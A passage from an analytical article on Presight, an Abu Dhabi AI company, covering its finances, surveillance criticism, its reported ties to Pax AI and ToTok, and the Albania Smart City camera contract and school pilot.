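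Presight's operations generated AED 218 million in cash in 2025, compared with a profit before tax of AED 785 million, though the company calls its cash generation "strong". With AED 2.17 billion in the bank and no debt, it can wait for the cash. The greater risk is that Presight would have to reverse revenue it has already reported if a project costs more than expected or a client disputes the work.

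In the first nine months of 2026, Presight's profit after tax rose 23.5% to AED 395.2 million and its revenue rose 23.6% to about AED 2.17 billion, according to TradeArabia's *Presight 9M profit after tax 23.5%, revenue up 23.6% to $590m* (2026). Both rates fall within the company's targets for 2025 to 2029. But the profit growth implies that Presight earned about AED 320 million in the first nine months of 2025, and so made more than half of that year's profit in the last quarter. To match that growth for the whole of 2026, it would need to earn about AED 427 million between October and December.

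## The critics' case: surveillance and weak oversight

Presight says it "excels at all-source data interpretation" in *Presight AI LTD*, a listing for the World Police Summit, a police trade event. This ability worries critics because a government that can search cameras, police files and public registers together can also follow individuals. Software can read a car's number plate from a roadside camera, find the owner in a register and look for the same plate on every other camera. Police can then see where that person has been, including to a protest or a journalist's office. This takes few officers, so cost no longer limits how many people a government can watch. The remaining limits are legal, and they work only if courts, regulators and reporters can find out what the police are doing.

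Most of the published criticism concerns G42, the UAE's security services or the governments that buy the systems, rather than Presight itself. One exception is The Wire China, which cited a New York Times report that American officials were particularly concerned about Presight, an arm of G42. It also mentioned a contract with the Maldives police and an agreement to work with the Singapore arm of Tongdun Technology, a Chinese company. But the officials were mainly worried about G42's links to China, which is a separate issue from how police use their own cameras.

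Wildcats and Black Sheep's *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune* alleges more directly that Presight sold police forces surveillance software closely resembling the systems Chinese police use. If so, the software can probably do much of what those systems do. But a resemblance doesn't show where the software came from or how any buyer used it.

### The reported link to Pax AI and ToTok

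A more damaging claim is that Presight grew out of Pax AI, a data-mining firm that American officials linked to a spying app. The app, ToTok, offered free video calls in a country that blocks such calls on WhatsApp and Skype. In 2019, The New York Times' *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It's Secretly a Spy Tool* reported that ToTok was a spying tool, citing the newspaper's own investigation and officials familiar with a classified intelligence assessment. Google and Apple removed ToTok from their app stores. Its developers denied the allegation.

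According to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the intelligence assessment and a technical analysis linked ToTok to Pax AI. The firm had offices in the same Abu Dhabi building as the UAE's signals intelligence agency. The Times wrote only that Pax AI "appears to be tied to" DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity company then under FBI investigation. DarkMatter's chief executive said in 2018 that the company took no part in hacking.

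There is more evidence connecting ToTok to G42. Bill Marczak, who studies government spyware at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, investigated the app's ownership, and G42 was reportedly the sole registered shareholder of the company behind it. Global Voices' *ToTok, Baz and others* (2025) describes G42 as the app's developer. These criticisms concern G42, Presight's parent. The original reporting on ToTok came about three years before Presight AI Holding existed, so it could not have named that company as Pax AI's successor.

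The evidence for the last step, from Pax AI to Presight, is circumstantial. According to The Wire China, Presight's chief technology officer, Xiaodong Zhou, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, both used to work at a firm called Pegasus. This DarkMatter subsidiary, unconnected with the Israeli spyware of the same name, had a "big data" contract with Dubai police in 2018. Ithildin, an anonymous online dossier, calls Pax AI a renamed Pegasus and a subsidiary of G42. If that is right, Pax AI and Presight had the same parent and a similar line of business. Some of Presight's subsidiaries were in business by 2020, early enough to have taken over Pax AI's work.

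This evidence makes the link plausible but doesn't prove it. A group can own two data companies, and an engineer can move between them, without one company becoming the other. An anonymous dossier is also too weak a source for a claim this serious. The former names of Presight's subsidiaries in Abu Dhabi's company registers could settle the question. So could the agreements under which G42 moved businesses into Presight in 2022, if they mention Pax AI's staff, contracts or software.

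### Albania: a contract without a tender

The evidence about Presight's own work is firmer in Albania, where journalists and regulators have examined a project that the company is still building. Taulant Balla, then interior minister, signed a memorandum with Presight in April 2024. The agreement was secret, according to Alfapress' *"Smart City"/ $140 million in debt*, an article by the Albanian fact-checking site Faktoje. Zawya reported that the Interior Ministry and Presight signed a letter of engagement in February 2025 in front of the UAE's president, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama and Presight's then chairman, Sultan Al Jaber. The contract followed in December 2025. Presight (2025) said it covered 20 cities and 28 border points.

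The ministry awarded the contract without a tender, after a special working group negotiated the terms, according to Alfapress' *The game continues*. The first cost estimate was $60 million, but the budget came to almost twice that.

| Budget item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | 62.4 |
| Software licences | 31.0 |
| Four years of maintenance | 17.1 |
| Professional services | 8.0 |
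| Total | 118.5 |

Some reports put the cost at about $140 million because they include Albania's 20% value-added tax. Alfapress's headline calls all of that debt, which is an exaggeration. The tax goes back to Albania's treasury, and a deputy interior minister, Besfort Lamallari, told a parliamentary committee that $20 million of the UAE's money is a grant, according to Albanian Daily News' *UAE to Provide EUR 108M for Monitoring System*. The rest is a $98.5 million loan from the Abu Dhabi Fund for Development, over 15 years at 4% interest. With equal yearly payments, the interest would come to about $34 million.

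The opposition Democratic Party alleges that the price was artificially inflated by up to $80 million, according to *Smart City/ Denoncimi i PD* (2026). The published budget isn't enough to confirm this. Middle East AI News' *Presight wins multi-year Albania Smart Nation AI contract* lists 2,239 number-plate cameras, 2,602 steerable cameras, 3,816 police body cameras, 100 radars and 100 traffic sensors. Dividing the hardware budget by the number of devices gives about $7,000 each. That seems expensive for a body camera, but the budget presumably also covers the control centre and network. Albania didn't ask for competing bids, which would have given a fair comparison.

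Alfapress also objects that the money will "fly back to Abu Dhabi", since Albania borrows it from an Abu Dhabi fund and pays it to an Abu Dhabi company. Such loans are common, and Albania gets a system for the money. But the loan makes the sale weaker evidence of foreign demand for Presight's products, because the government that indirectly part-owns Presight is also financing the purchase.

### The government's case

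Rama says the project is about police capacity. "It is not a surveillance project based on cameras," he said in a speech published in the Albanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *"Smart City Albania", a major step toward strengthening public safety*. But in the same speech he described a "magic eye" that "sees, identifies, records and marks the offender", and said that street criminals known to the police would always be under surveillance.

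His better argument is that the system also monitors the police. Body cameras will send footage to the operations room when an officer argues with a citizen. Supervisors will notice if anyone switches a camera off, and will be able to see where every patrol car is. This could help people whom officers mistreat, but the footage goes to other police officers, and the people mistreated will still need a way to obtain it.

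Rama also said that crime, absenteeism and cheating had fallen sharply in UAE schools that use the technology. He gave no figures, so nobody can check the claim or tell how much of any fall was due to the cameras.

### Cameras in 20 schools

Albania is testing the system in 20 schools, most of them in Tirana and neighbouring Kamëz. Balla signed the memorandum with Presight seven months before a pupil, Martin Cani, was fatally stabbed near a Tirana school in November 2024. Rama calls the project his answer to the stabbing. The stabbing may explain why the government started with schools, but it happened too late to explain why the government chose the project.

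The schools already had cameras. Software now analyses the pictures and sends alerts to the authorities, according to Delia-Kaci in *Si po përdoret IA-ja për sigurinë në shkollat e Shqipërisë*, a report for RFE/RL that Gazeta Shqip republished. The Interior Ministry told RFE/RL that it would not process sound. The ministry also said it had consulted parents, but Ermelinda Hoxhaj, a mother of two and an activist in a parents' group, said it had not. The education ministry did not answer when asked for evidence of any consultation.

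Likmeta's *Komisioneri ngre shqetësime për kamerat ‘inteligjente’ në shkolla*, which Epoka e Re carried in November 2026, describes a draft report by Albania's data-protection commissioner that the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) had obtained. The commissioner's staff had visited all 20 schools, which have about 30 cameras each. The software scans for weapons, fights, gatherings, unauthorised entry, smoking and vaping.

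The commissioner found that the project's technical study and contract did not fully address data-protection law. They did not properly set out the legal basis for the monitoring or show why it was necessary and proportionate. Albanian law also requires a written assessment of the likely harm before any high-risk use of personal data, and the commissioner found no record that anyone had made or planned one.

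Security was also poor. The draft says that default passwords are "currently" in use "for all", but doesn't specify whether this means every type of user or whether any intruder has exploited them. Some head teachers and stand-ins could open recordings without documented permission, and staff called their training unclear. Three months earlier, in *Projekti “Smart City”* (2026), another BIRN report, parents and experts had warned about hacking. The use of default passwords, an elementary mistake, gives that warning a good deal of support.

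These findings mainly concern the Albanian authorities, which decide why they collect the data and who may see it. But Presight is carrying out the project, and changing default passwords is normally part of installing a system. The draft does not establish whether Presight, the ministry or the schools were responsible for changing them.

Albania's ombudsman first told Faktoje that it had received no complaints and would act only on specific ones. Franc Nuri, the Democratic Party's human rights secretary, then filed a request, and in August 2026 the ombudsman opened an investigation into whether the project respects the constitution and privacy law, according to Maska.al's *“Smart City” nën hetim* (2026). Three assistant commissioners are working on it, and the office may bring in an outside expert. The European Commission, which monitors Albania as a candidate for EU membership, told Faktoje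 that it was up to Albania to judge individual contracts.

In mid-November 2026, the commissioner's report was still a draft and the school system still a pilot. Rama had said in July that all of Albania would be "live" within 12 months, according to Abc News' *Në 12 muajt e ardhshëm e gjithë Shqipëria do të jetë live*. The financing agreement allowed one year for the work. If that year began with the contract in December 2025, Rama's timeline could put completion about seven months late.

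### Do the systems identify individuals?

Software can flag a fight without identifying the people in it. It identifies people only when it matches a face or number plate to a name. The Albanian project will do this with number plates, since Rama wants police to catch drivers who haven't paid their vehicle tax.

It is less clear whether the systems recognise faces. The school functions described in the commissioner's draft don't include face recognition. But the Interior Ministry told RFE/RL that any processing of personal data, including "face analyses", would follow the law. Orkidea Xhaferraj, a digital-policy expert, told the broadcaster that the systems do recognise faces, and that the public doesn't know whether they also analyse emotions. "Face analysis" could mean anything from detecting a face to finding its owner in a police database. Still, Rama's promise to keep known criminals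 under constant watch would be hard to fulfil without face matching.

Presight works on identification technology. Officials in Astana say their cameras recognise people, and in October 2023 Presight (2023) announced a joint venture with TOTM Technologies, a Singapore biometrics company, to sell digital identity services. For Albania, the contract's list of functions would show what the ministry bought, and the system's settings would show which functions it has switched on. If there is a watchlist, the public also needs to know who can add names to it and how people can have theirs removed.

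Audits for bias are a common response to worries about identification. An audit can test, for example, whether software makes more mistakes with women or darker-skinned people, which matters because a false match can lead to an arrest. A useful audit reports error rates for the client's own cameras and lighting. But even a perfect result would not answer the main objection, because a model that recognises everyone equally well is also better at finding dissidents.

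The software's mistakes can affect pupils even if it never identifies them by name. If each of the pilot's 600 or so cameras produced one false alarm a day, staff would have to check about 600 a day, and the checks could easily become a formality. The commissioner warned that no pupil should face consequences without a proper human assessment. The Interior Ministry says it will keep alerts for a year. Users can mark an alert as wrong, but the ministry hasn't explained whether false alerts will stay in the police system for that long.

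### Who can see the data, and under what law?

Presight responds to privacy concerns by saying that the client controls the data. The Interior Ministry told RFE/RL that schools would keep footage for a month, that police would store the alerts and related data centrally for a year, and that everything would stay in Albania. The commissioner has already found schools keeping footage for more than 30 days.

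Xhaferraj points out that keeping a server in Albania does not prevent someone abroad from logging in to it. The contract includes four years of maintenance, and Rama said that "our dear friends from Abu Dhabi" would bring a management system to support the Albanian team. Remote maintenance is normal for complex software and is not evidence of spying, but it means the server's location doesn't establish who can see the data. The maintenance terms, a list of administrator accounts and an independent review of the access logs would be a much better guide to who has access.

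Certification to ISO 27701, an international standard for managing personal information, would help only in part. It would mean that an outside auditor had found a working system for handling personal data at Presight, with assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and written procedures. It would not establish that a police force has a lawful reason to watch someone. Each certificate also has a stated scope, which may cover only certain offices or services, so one for Presight's offices in Abu Dhabi would not have affected the passwords used in Tirana's schools.

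UAE law gives residents much less protection from the state than Albanian law does. The main data-protection law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, gives people the right to see, correct and delete data that companies hold about them. But it exempts government data, government bodies that process personal data, and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. These exemptions cover much of Presight's most sensitive work, including its systems for police and prosecutors. The financial free zone where Presight is registered has its own data-protection rules, which may bind the company when it handles data itself, but they don't govern what the police do.

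Presight's promise of client control therefore means different things in the two countries. The Albanian police answer to a commissioner who can inspect the system, and a journalist obtained and published the draft findings. This oversight came only after the cameras were running, and it may change little. A resident of Abu Dhabi who suspects that the police are misusing the same kind of software can't rely on the main privacy law, and is unlikely to read about any misuse in the local press, which the state regulates with Presight's help.

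### Would Presight refuse a client or a use?

Presight describes its products as "responsible AI". That would mean more if the company named the uses it rules out, such as tracking journalists, or the kinds of government it won't supply. It already supports policing and media screening, which are among the uses a cautious supplier would be most likely to restrict.

Roger Tejwani, Presight's senior director of investor relations, told EnterpriseAM that the company plans to expand its defence products. He said its crisis platform in Abu Dhabi had been "very active" during the recent regional war, when the company added new uses in real time. Helping a city through an attack is a good use of such a system, but uses added in an emergency often remain afterwards, and outsiders cannot tell which of these did.

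Presight could answer the question by publishing its rules for accepting work and at least one example of a contract or function it turned down. It would also need a contractual right to withdraw support from a client that broke those rules. Clients' control of the software makes this harder, because Presight can't easily know when to object if it can't see how a police force uses it.
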